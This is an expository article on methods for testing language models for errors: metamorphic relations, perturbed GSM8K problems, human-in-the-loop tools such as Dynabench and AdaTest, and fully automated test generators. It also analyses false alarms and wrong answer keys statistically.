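They passed because a metamorphic test checks only whether two outputs have the expected relationship to each other. If a model has learned the wrong capital for a country, it will probably give the same wrong city however the tester words the question, and so pass an invariance test. The hate-speech product SiftNinja, which labeled nearly everything harmless, would pass almost any invariance test, just as a program that returns zero for every number satisfies the sine relation. Relations that require the output to change can expose a model that always gives the same answer, but not one that has learned a wrong fact and reasons sensibly from it.

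The 27% figure may even be too high. On the task of naming relationships, 87% of the original answers were wrong according to the labels, probably because many relationships have several correct names and the dataset stores only one. Without that task, the relations caught roughly 18% of the wrong answers. For questions about a passage, they caught about one in eight.

A broken relation also isn't a very efficient guide to errors in the original answers. The original answer was wrong in 48% of tests with a broken relation, compared with 37% of all tests. The relations are most useful in the 11% of tests where the original answer was right but the relation broke. If those reports are genuine, the model fails on the changed text, which the labeled dataset could not have revealed because it doesn't contain that text.

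### False alarms

Three of the researchers divided 967 violations among themselves (937 according to the paper's introduction) and judged 62% to be real errors. They had drawn three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so rare violations counted as much as common ones. Multiplying 18% by 62% gives only a rough estimate, about 11%, of the share of all tests that exposed a real error.

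The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input, meaning that R_i in the definition was false. One program that imitates misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and no reader could be expected to recover the word. Sometimes the change was too small, as when a relation required a different answer but the new text still supported the old one. Replacing a word with a synonym can also be harmless in one task but not in another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" leaves a question about buildings the same, whereas replacing "great" with "superb" may reasonably raise a sentiment score.

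Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. On questions about a passage, 31% of false alarms arose because the similarity score did not match "unknown" with another way of saying that the passage gives no answer. On the relationship task, 24% arose because the two answers differed but were both right. For example, a model may call Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one answer and his "successor" in another.

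Repeating a test does not reliably separate real errors from false alarms. Among the violations the researchers had read, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs. When the change had altered the meaning, 46% recurred in all ten, as one would expect if the model was correctly giving different answers to different questions.

People who design relations by hand make this mistake too. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) defines a negation test in which the answer should reverse. Its example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" But "not uncommon" means nearly the same as "common", so a model that interprets both questions correctly should give the same answer to each, and would fail the test.

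### New versions of mathematics problems

Mathematics problems avoid some of these difficulties, because a program can calculate the right answer to each new version. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer. They then generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 test sets of 100 questions. Unlike a paraphrase test, this design detects when a model makes the same mistake in every version.

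Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 of them scored higher on the original 100 problems than they typically did on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied among the new sets, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst. The researchers suggested that some models had seen the original problems in training, and argued that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data without really reasoning.

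The dispute that followed was mostly about statistics. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in 2025, pointed out that scores on sets of 100 questions will vary anyway. For a model with a true accuracy of 82%, about what Phi-3.5-mini achieved, the standard deviation from chance alone is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 3.8 percentage points.

With 50 independent sets, the best and worst scores would typically lie about 17 points apart, so a 15-point gap is unsurprising. The critics also compared each model's score on the original problems with its average on the new ones. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new ones, and one did significantly better. Across all the models, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

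They also found that the new problems were sometimes harder. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original problem involved 62 toys, but the new versions used between 100 and 500. The critics estimated that smaller numbers would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 82.1% to 86.6%. That difference is more than half as large as the model's drop on the whole benchmark, but it comes from only one template.

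Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their analysis let difficulty vary by problem, because 50 versions of the same problem are not independent evidence. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new problems contained larger numbers overall, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and adjusting for this removed the effect in about half of the eight.

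The remaining failures had different apparent causes. The drop for Microsoft's Phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that its errors were in arithmetic. The drop for Google's small Gemma-2b disappeared when the worked examples in its instructions began by listing the known quantities, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to which object. These problems need different fixes, so the explanation matters more here than the average score.

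On the whole, the critics have the stronger argument. GSM-Symbolic showed that some small models of 2024 were fragile, but its evidence from changed names and numbers was too weak to support a conclusion about language models in general. The effect also seems to have shrunk. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared original and changed versions of 1,000 of these problems on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. When the model reasoned step by step in words, its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the changed versions. Having it write and run code gave no improvement, perhaps because its errors no longer came from grade-school arithmetic.

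### Harder problems and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions by adding conditions. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. In the next version the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the answer is $24. A third version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the answer to $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition, and scores varied more between sets.

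The longer problem is harder, so this is not an invariance test. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, will complete three steps correctly 86% of the time and five steps 77% of the time. Its scores will also vary more, because the variance p(1 − p) grows as the accuracy p falls towards one half. Accuracy can decline this way even if the model always chooses the right steps and only makes arithmetic errors.

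The most striking results came from adding an irrelevant clause, which testers had tried before. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints a 2023 example in which Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Jessica is therefore 24. An extra sentence about the age of Claire's father does not change that, but it led a model to the wrong answer.

In the version by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama 3 and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across the whole test, accuracy fell for every model, in one case by more than 65%. The critics in ICLR Blogposts confirmed that this drop was statistically significant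 for all 25 models.

But significance does not show that the added clauses were irrelevant. Apple, where most of the GSM-Symbolic researchers worked, did not release this part of the data, so the forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a replacement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 clauses in the style of the published examples. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each was irrelevant and accepted only 117. One rejected clause mentioned that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could change his points total. One accepted clause offered a discount on orders larger than the one in the problem.

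With all 945 clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops similar to those in 2024, when GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. With the 117 accepted clauses, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent failures were therefore probably responses to ambiguous questions. For example, a person who reads that a tree has 20 apricots and that four are unusually small may also wonder why the question mentions their size.

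The test could miss a modest weakness, because at 95% accuracy the standard error on 117 questions is about 2 points. Claude Opus also checked the clauses and accepted 36%, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, which shows how much judgment the task needs. Because both checkers were language models, they may have rejected clauses that people would find plainly irrelevant but that confuse language models. Removing those clauses would hide the failures the test was meant to find. Having people check the clauses, preferably Apple's original ones, could settle this.

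The kiwi problem is still a fair test because small kiwis still count as kiwis. The newer result is a stronger reason to doubt the size of the 2024 drop than to excuse the answer to that problem.

Other recent benchmarks change less of the problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changes only the presentation, on the grounds that new numbers alter the mathematics itself. Its method works automatically on any mathematics dataset in a standard typesetting format, so testers can apply it to much harder problems than those in GSM8K. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes only names or number formats in the grade-school problems, such as "$5" to "5 dollars".

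### What an invariance failure shows

When a model gives two different answers to the same question, a tester without labels can tell that the answers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong or whether both are. In the LLMorph data, the original answer was right in about half of the reported violations, so the change to the input does not always cause the error.

One remedy is to start from problems with known answers. *Fragile Reasoning* counts a "flip" only when the model answers the original correctly and the changed version incorrectly. This shows which answer is wrong, but some flips can still be random. If a model answers every question correctly 95% of the time, whatever the wording, it will flip on 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 5%, of pairs. It will go from wrong to right just as often. Testers should therefore count changes in both directions, and conclude that the rewording hurt accuracy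 only if changes from right to wrong are clearly more common.

These tests can find failures on inputs that users might never send. People make typing errors and add irrelevant details, but they rarely write "apitpul". Like a failure rate on a CheckList template, the 18% average in LLMorph does not measure how often models fail in use, because the researchers chose the relations and did not weight them by how often each change appears in real messages. A developer could better estimate the failure rate in use by building relations from the misspellings and rewordings that users actually send.

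A single broken pair can suggest a failure region, because the difference between its two texts points to a feature that may cause trouble, such as a negation or a large number. To confirm it, the tester needs many pairs that differ in the same way and a failure rate well above the rate for unchanged text. Phi-2's trouble with arithmetic is better confirmed than most of the violations in LLMorph, because it disappeared when a computer did the sums.

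Terragni recommends a more modest use, in which a developer picks five to ten relations suited to the product, tests them whenever the model or its instructions change, and watches for a rise in the violation rate. False alarms matter less here because many of them will occur both before and after the update. But a steady rate doesn't show that the system is right, because the rate can stay the same or even fall when an update leaves an error in place or makes the model wrong more consistently.

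## Tests proposed by a model and chosen by a person, from 2021

Testers write a checklist or a metamorphic relation before they know how the target model will respond. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) instead put target models on a website where people could type an input, see the answer at once and try again. Later tools added a second model, the generator, which suggests what to type.

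### Writing tests against a live model

On Dynabench, people try to write inputs that the target model gets wrong but another person would get right. Each writer supplies the correct answer, and other people check the inputs that fooled the model. Developers can then train a better model on the results and start a new round with that model as the target. Kiela and colleagues reported on four tasks.

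| Task on Dynabench | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one text supports another | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Detecting hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The people who wrote these examples were trying to cause errors, so ordinary users would presumably see far fewer. But the examples revealed weaknesses that older benchmarks had missed. On the first task, models that scored above 90% on older datasets scored below 50% on the examples from the second and third rounds. The researchers also retrained the hate-speech model on the new examples after each round, and the final version scored 94% on HateCheck, better than any model HateCheck's creators had tested.

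The method is expensive. An example for the first task cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two older datasets of the same kind. The cost also rises as models improve, because more attempts fail to expose an error. In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers wrote questions to fool a stronger question-answering model and earned a bonus for each confirmed error. Only 1.86% of the questions exposed one, which meant about 80 minutes of work per error.

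Kiela and colleagues also acknowledged that people who write to fool a model may produce unnatural text or keep returning to one weakness they know. For sentiment analysis, workers who edited a sentence from a real review wrote more varied tests than workers who started from scratch. This suggests testers benefit from having something to react to.

### Suggestions from a generator

Bartolo and colleagues had a generator suggest questions about a passage, and a worker could accept, edit or reject each one. They compared several ways of choosing the suggestions, and three other workers checked each finished question.

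| Setting in Bartolo and colleagues | Questions the model failed | Seconds per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, no suggestions | 0.63% | 11,537 |
| Ordinary questions, most probable suggestions | 0.62% | 8,708 |
| Ordinary questions, suggestions the model answers badly | 4.02% | 1,760 |
| Questions meant to fool the model, no suggestions | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Questions meant to fool the model, suggestions the model answers badly | 9.46% | 668 |

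The first three rows show that the benefit came mainly from the choice of suggestions. Suggesting the questions to which the generator assigned the highest probability saved time but exposed no more errors. Running the suggestions on the target model first, and showing the worker those it answered badly, raised the failure rate about sixfold. The last row overstates the effect of that choice, because the generator there had also learned from older questions that fooled models, and the program suggested an answer along with each question.

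### How AdaTest works

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, used the same kind of ranking in a tool called AdaTest, which used OpenAI's GPT-3 to suggest tests. They added a loop in which the tests a person accepts shape the next suggestions.

1. The tester opens a topic, such as negation, that contains a few tests. Each test has an input and an expectation, for example that the model should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative.
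2. The program puts about seven of these tests into a prompt, as a plain list.
3. The generator adds one more item to the list. The program repeats this request, typically 25 to 150 times, to collect many separate suggestions.
4. The program runs every suggestion on the target model and sorts the suggestions by how badly the model did.
5. The tester reads the top few, keeps the valid ones, and files them under the topic or a new subtopic. The topics form a tree, like folders on a computer.
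6. The program builds the next prompt from the enlarged topic.

The program sorts tests by a failure score. For a test where the model should not answer "negative", the score can be the probability the model gives to "negative", which separates tests it nearly failed from those it passed easily. The program tends to choose high-scoring tests for the prompt and puts the highest last, because GPT-3 gives more weight to the end of a prompt. To keep the suggestions varied, it penalizes tests that resemble those already in the prompt, adds random noise to the scores, and skips some tests at random. It asks for one new item at a time because longer lists tended to converge on a single subject.

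One participant in the experiments accepted the following suggestions in order. All four sentences are negative, so the model fails a test if it labels the sentence positive. The last column shows the model's confidence in the positive label.

| Test in Ribeiro and Lundberg | Result | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | Model passes | 0 |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | Model passes | 0.28 |
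| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | Model fails | 0.6 |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | Model fails | 0.94 |

The model chose among three labels, so "positive" could not have had the highest score at 0.28 and must have had it at 0.6. The third sentence was therefore already a failure, and the fourth was a worse one. A tester who saw only passes and failures would have had no reason to prefer the second sentence to the first. The score showed that the second was closer to failing, so the search could move in that direction. Adaptive random testing instead moves away from inputs that passed.

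The sequence ends with a failure case but doesn't yet identify a failure region. The last step changed the food and added "very", and either change could have raised the score. To find out which did, the tester would have to make each change separately.

The person's main job is to reject bad tests. When Ribeiro and Lundberg tested statements about identity, the generator produced "I am tired of being silenced" as a statement that the model under test should not call negative. The model called it negative, which was correct. Because a correct answer counts as a failure whenever the expectation is wrong, sorting by failure score pushes such tests towards the top of the list, which the person sees first.

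### Failures found per minute

Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people with a background in machine learning or language technology and had them use both AdaTest and CheckList. The participants tested Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which suggested the next word of a sentence. Each person completed eight tasks of eight minutes, starting each one with four tests that the model passed. The researchers built a web page for CheckList with an interface similar to AdaTest's, and they excluded invalid tests and near-duplicates from their counts.

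The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. The advantage was consistent across people and topics, except in one case where a participant found one fewer failure with AdaTest.

In eight minutes, however, a participant using CheckList may barely have had time to write one template, at the pace Bhatt and colleagues reported. The experiment is good evidence that AdaTest finds failures faster at the start, but it can't show whether the fivefold advantage would last through a day of testing.

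More importantly, the new participants found many failures in two topics that had seemed safe. Ribeiro and colleagues had tested the same Microsoft service in 2020 and found failure rates of 4% on a test that included clearly positive sentences and 0% on negated positive ones. The service correctly labeled "I really liked this place" as positive, but labeled "I really like this place" as neutral. It also correctly labeled "I will not be coming back" as negative, but switched to positive when the writer added that they were sure they could find a better place.

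The company may have changed its service between the two studies, but even if it didn't, the results don't conflict, because AdaTest tested sentences with tenses and structures that the CheckList templates didn't cover. The new failures also don't show that the true failure rate in these topics was high, since the program had searched for failures.

In another experiment, 24 Americans with no background in programming or data science tested Perspective, Google Jigsaw's program for detecting toxic comments, by looking for acceptable political statements that it labeled as toxic. They first spent five minutes with a Dynabench-like tool that updated the prediction at every keystroke, then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

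People always used AdaTest second, so some of this gain could have come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that practice could account for a factor of at most 2.5, based on how much people improved with the first tool from one topic to the next. Even if practice did account for a factor of 2.5, AdaTest would still have been about four times as fast.

The researchers also asked a bilingual person with no technical background to test two commercial systems. In English-to-Portuguese translation, this person found 32 cases of wrong or inconsistent grammatical gender with AdaTest and 4 without it. In a system that picks out people's names, they found 16 failures with AdaTest and none without it. In one of the 16, the system labeled "Nathan the dog" as a person.

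### The influence of who the tester is

Half of the 24 participants described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. Each wrote some statements as themselves and others while posing as someone from the opposite side. Ribeiro and Lundberg then asked six other people to check the failures attributed to their own side and say whether they could see themselves posting those statements. These reviewers accepted about twice as many when the writer actually shared their politics.

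This matters because the test's label depends on the writer's judgment. If a progressive invents a conservative comment that no conservative would post, the program may be right to flag it, in which case the test hasn't found a failure. AdaTest can supply more sentences, but the tester still needs the experience to judge them. A company that tests a moderation system with employees of similar backgrounds could therefore find many failures and still know little about how the system treats everyone else.

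Six raters are too few to establish the size of the effect, and outsiders are especially likely to caricature political views. The effect would probably be much smaller in tests of arithmetic. For hate speech, HateCheck also drew on the knowledge of people close to the problem, by interviewing them.

### Repairing the failures

Each accepted test is a labeled example, so developers can use it to train the target model further. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that the first attempt to fix a failure this way often caused new problems. They trained a RoBERTa sentiment model on neutral statements about immigration that it had wrongly labeled negative. The model stopped making that error but began labeling almost every statement about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban", which they expected it to label negative. It had learned to predict the neutral label from the word "immigration"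 and related terms.

They therefore ran the search again on the repaired model, found the new failures, and trained on both sets together. They repeated this until new failures became hard to find, which took three or four rounds on average. The old tests can no longer be used to measure the model once it has trained on them, so the method only works if people can write new ones with little effort.

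They repaired six topics in each of two tasks, sentiment analysis and duplicate question detection, and compared the AdaTest loop with training on 50 CheckList examples per topic. The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, on the original validation data and on a harder set from another source.

| Test set in Ribeiro and Lundberg | Before repair | CheckList data | AdaTest loop |
|---|---|---|---|
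| Duplicate questions, original data | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, harder set | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, original data | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, harder set | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The repairs lowered accuracy on the original data by about a point and raised it by much more on the harder sets. The 53.8% on duplicate questions is still poor, because random guessing would get about half right.

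Ribeiro and Lundberg also ran the full CheckList suites and counted a topic as fixed if its failure rate fell from above 20% to below 20%. For detecting duplicate questions, the AdaTest loop fixed 11 topics and broke none. Training instead on thousands of automatically altered sentences fixed two and broke one. Training on CheckList examples often broke other topics, and so did training on AdaTest's first round alone. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from testing again after each repair.

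A topic counted as fixed may still contain failures. The researchers had just shown that a topic with a low CheckList failure rate can contain many. Microsoft, where both researchers worked, acknowledged in its account of AdaTest that a repaired model may still contain another shortcut.

The most practical evidence comes from a team building a program to find tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had spent three months on the project and had already used CheckList and GPT-3 to look for failures and write extra training data. Its best model had an F1 score of 66 out of 100 on new data. After the team used AdaTest for about four hours, the score was 77, and a second dataset gave almost the same result. The team also found failures in types of sentence it had not considered, such as "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". This evidence covers only one team and one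 product, but the comparison is more convincing than most because the team had already tried hard to solve the same problem with the same generator.

### What people added in AdaTest++

AdaTest gives testers little control beyond accepting or rejecting its suggestions. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) pointed out that testers cannot tell what the generator treats as similar and its suggestions may lack variety. Their version, AdaTest++, lets testers ask for tests in ordinary language, shows the whole topic tree, and adds a "Not sure" option for answers that are hard to judge.

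Rastogi and colleagues first watched six researchers, who had each studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years, use a prototype. One saw that the target model had labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. The researcher guessed that the model might miss an unhappy second half when the first half was happy, and looked for more sentences with that structure. Rastogi's team turned such strategies into prompts with blanks for less experienced testers to fill in.

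Six employees of a large technology company then used the finished tool for half an hour each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment service for bias, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering program based on GPT-3. They found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. The generator wrote 80% of the failing tests in the sentiment task and 64% in the question-answering task.

People contributed most of the ideas about where to look for failures. One noticed a child's mathematics textbook nearby and began asking simple arithmetic questions. Another remembered asking a search engine about restaurants in Seattle. People also applied patterns they noticed in one topic to another. After seeing the sentiment service label a sentence about helping homeless people as negative, one participant moved to the topic of computing jobs and tried "He teaches programming to homeless kids."

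The participants also looked mainly for evidence that they were right, which is a common weakness. Two who suspected that the program was bad at arithmetic didn't save the questions it answered correctly. Without those questions, nobody can calculate the failure rate needed to confirm a failure region.

The study had no group using the original AdaTest, so it can't show that the new features help people find failures faster. Rastogi and colleagues compare their rate of 0.83 failures per minute with 0.6 to 2 in earlier AdaTest studies, but participants in those studies had an easier task because they were given a specific topic and starting tests. Some of the failures are also debatable, such as the answer that the best band is "probably Radiohead", which the researchers treated as a sign of Western bias.

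### A shopping assistant in 2026

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested a newer tool of this kind with 71 students, most of whom had never done such work. The students looked for failures in a shopping assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5, such as invented product details, recommendations that ignored the customer's budget, and biased or unsafe advice. Each student worked for 12 minutes with help from AI and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the help first.

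The students' help consisted of a generator that suggested messages to send, a judge that flagged possible failures, and a third program that drafted the report. With this help, the average student's share of successful messages rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success with or without it.

When the students wrote their own messages, they also succeeded more often with help (12.9% of the time) than without it (4.4%). They may have learned from the suggestions, as several said they had. But six said the suggestions narrowed their thinking. One began to write in the same style after using a few.

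The judge had a more worrying influence. It flagged a failure in 89% of the assisted exchanges, but the researchers counted only 16% as successes, so many of the flags were probably minor or mistaken. Some students complained that it reported too much. Yet in 96% of the flagged exchanges, the student recorded the same type of failure as the judge, and students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged.

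AdaTest relies on a person to throw out invalid tests, and this result suggests that people may do that less carefully when they have already seen a program's verdict. Classroom volunteers with 12 minutes are perhaps more likely to accept a verdict than a developer who has to fix the problem. A simple precaution would be to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the program's.

### Speed and coverage

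Failures per minute is a convenient measure, but it doesn't account for whether the failures have different causes. A tester who finds 20 sentences in ten minutes that all fail for the same reason has a rate of two failures per minute. Another who finds five in the same time that fail for different reasons has a rate of only 0.5, but has probably told the developer more. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates from their counts, but two quite different sentences can still fail for the same reason. For example, all 32 translation failures found by the bilingual tester involved grammatical gender.

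AdaTest's search also tends to stay near its starting point. The program builds prompts from tests in the current topic, and strongly penalizes tests from elsewhere unless the topic is nearly empty. This keeps the suggestions relevant, but someone must first open the right topic. In both main experiments, the researchers chose the topics. The search can reach new areas, since the tool can suggest new topic names and the team working on meeting notes found unexpected kinds of failure. However, Ribeiro and Lundberg warned that fewer suggestions are valid when the topic is broad.

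Test trees carry over well from one model to another. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran a tree built for Microsoft's sentiment service on Google's, most topics revealed failures immediately, though the topic on immigration revealed none until one more round of suggestions. Reusing a tree is useful for a developer with a new model, but it means each new search starts from the same points as the last.

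Comparing what different testers find is one way to judge how much remains unfound. If a system had ten failure regions and two people each found five at random, they would share 2.5 on average. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, the six participants created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. This could mean that many more remained to be found, but the evidence is weak because the participants were working on two different tasks, some may have used different names for similar problems, and a topic is not necessarily a failure region.

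Park and colleagues came closest to measuring coverage directly. With the tool's help, the average student tried 3.3 of the study's categories of approach instead of 2.5, a statistically significant increase. The average number of failure types targeted rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which was not significant. The 71 students as a group had already covered every category without help, so the tool broadened what individuals tried but did not increase the group's measured coverage. The researchers had fixed the categories in advance, so an unexpected kind of failure would not have had its own category.

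Park and colleagues also showed the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online shops. The practitioners wanted to know what the students had tested as well as what had failed. One asked for the success rate in each category, which requires a record of every attempt, including those the assistant answered correctly.

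## Tests written and graded by models alone, from 2022

In AdaTest, a person reads the generator's suggestions and throws out the bad ones. If a model takes over that job, testing can run unattended and produce thousands of tests, but no person checks them for mistakes. In the basic pipeline, a generator writes a test case, the target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. One model can fill two or all three of these roles.

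The approach began in safety testing. *AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) credits Ethan Perez and his co-workers with proposing in 2022 that language models write the attacks on other language models. Such tests are fairly easy to mark because, as *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) points out, the correct response to a harmful request is always to decline it. Each question about history or algebra, by contrast, needs its own answer key, which is either the right answer or a program that checks for it. Without a person in the pipeline, the key has to come from a model, or from something the model can look up or run.

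### AutoDetect

Cheng and colleagues took the key from a stronger model. Their pipeline, AutoDetect, divides the work among three roles, all filled by language models.

1. The "Examiner" breaks a task, such as high-school mathematics, into categories and narrower points to test.
2. The "Questioner" writes five questions on each point.
3. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to each question. The target model answers as well, and GPT-4 scores its answer out of ten against the reference. A score of three or less counts as a failure.
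4. The Questioner writes more questions, guided by those that scored worst.
5. The "Assessor" reads the low-scoring answers and suggests new weak points, which the Examiner adds to the list.

Cheng and colleagues tested ten models on following instructions, mathematics and Python coding. The average failure rate across the three was 69.0% for the smallest Llama 2 model, 36.1% for GPT-3.5, 31.0% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 21.5% for the larger Llama 3 model. One question was to find the angle opposite the longest side of a triangle with sides 7, 24 and 25. The correct answer is 90 degrees, but Mistral Large answered about 82.8 degrees.

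Three annotators checked 150 items. They found 98.0% of the questions reasonable and 87.3% of GPT-4's reference answers correct. They agreed with 88.7% of the pass-or-fail verdicts, though they agreed only moderately with each other.

These errors did not hide the differences between models, because AutoDetect's ranking closely matched one based on people's votes. They matter much more for individual failures. The larger Llama 3 model failed only 10.2% of the questions on following instructions, which is lower than the 11.3% of verdicts that the annotators rejected overall. Some of the rejected verdicts may have been passes, and the error rate may differ by task, but these figures can't show that most of that model's reported failures were real.

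Cheng and colleagues also trained the target models on about 1,000 of the questions with GPT-4's answers. The smallest Llama 2 model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, rose from 18.9% to 25.9%. Some of that gain probably came from learning from a stronger model's answers, but training on questions from an untargeted method raised the score only to 21.5%, so at least some of the weaknesses seem to have been real.

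### AutoBencher

Li and colleagues gave the generator information that the target model did not have access to. Their program, AutoBencher, proposes a topic, checks that it is important enough, and writes 50 questions on it. For most subjects, the topic's Wikipedia article must have at least 500,000 views. AutoBencher then uses the target model's accuracy on each topic to choose the next ones. A full run cost about $15.

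Workers on an online crowdsourcing site checked the finished tests and found errors in about 5% of them.

| Subject in Li and colleagues | Where the key comes from | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Python code that the generator writes and the program runs | 3% |
| Economics | Wikipedia articles | 3% |
| History | Wikipedia articles | 6.7% |
| Science | Wikipedia articles | 7.2% |

For tests in other languages, the generator writes the question and answer in English and a model translates both.

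Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on human-written economics tests, but sixteenth on AutoBencher's questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. In history, the best model failed 44.0% of AutoBencher's questions and 10.3% of human-written ones. If 6.7% of AutoBencher's history questions were faulty, they could explain at most 6.7/44.0, or about 15%, of that model's failures.

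An answer key can be true and still be bad. One question asks for "a byproduct" of Ford's decision to raise wages, and the key is that his workers could afford to become customers. Someone who answered that fewer workers quit would also be right. Another question asks what happened to the ammonoids, a group of extinct sea animals, *during* the Permian extinction, but the key describes something that happened ten million years earlier.

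### Automated Capability Discovery

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) gave the generator almost complete freedom over what to test. They call the generator the "scientist" and the target model the "subject".

The scientist reads a random sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind of task, written as a short Python program. The program contains several versions of the task, instructions for the subject, and a way to mark the answers. The scientist also checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty, then discards the task if it is too similar to its nearest neighbors in the archive. The subject attempts each remaining task several times, and the system records a failure if the subject consistently gets it wrong. Code marks tasks with a single right answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest.

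With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. They ranged from Sudoku to legal interpretation. People recruited online considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers mostly matched the automated judge's, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. The judge was slightly too lenient, and agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult. But the reviewers had at most two minutes per task, so they may also have misjudged some of the hard ones. An F1 score also doesn't give the share of reported failures that are real.

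Lu and colleagues print two correct answers that the judge marked wrong. In one, GPT-4o gave both solutions to 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0, which are 1 and −2.5. They suggest that the grading program sometimes misread the format of an answer.

Even one of the failures they highlight is doubtful. The task was to take "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", reverse the order of the words, capitalize each word, and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o answered "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The". Most people would expect the answer to begin with "Cat". But the second step changes "dog" to "Dog", so a program that followed the steps literally would find no "dog" to replace and would give the same answer as GPT-4o. The model may instead have forgotten the last step, but this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

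One highlighted success has a worse problem, because the object in the task appears to be impossible. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views. The front view shows a square with sides of 4 units and a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total height of 7 units, but the side view gives the total height as 5. GPT-4o described a pyramid and passed.

### How wrong keys become reported failures

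An error rate of 3% or 5% may sound harmless, and for a weak target model it is. Let f be the share of tests that the target model truly gets wrong, and k the share of tests with a wrong key. Assume that a wrong key always makes a right answer look wrong, and that a wrong answer always counts as wrong. The share of tests reported as failures is then

f + k(1 − f).

The second term comes from faults in the tests, so their share of the reported failures is

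k(1 − f) / (f + k(1 − f)).

The table applies this to 10,000 tests, of which 3% have a wrong key.

| True failure rate | Real failures | False reports | False share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 240 | 11% |
| 5% | 500 | 285 | 36% |
| 2% | 200 | 294 | 60% |
| 1% | 100 | 297 | 75% |

The share of tests with wrong answer keys is the same in every row. As the target model improves, it makes fewer real errors, so wrong keys account for a larger share of the reported failures. If 12.7% of reference answers were wrong, as in AutoDetect, and the model's true failure rate were 2%, 86% of the reported failures would be false. Lowering that to 10% would require no more than about one wrong key in 440 tests.

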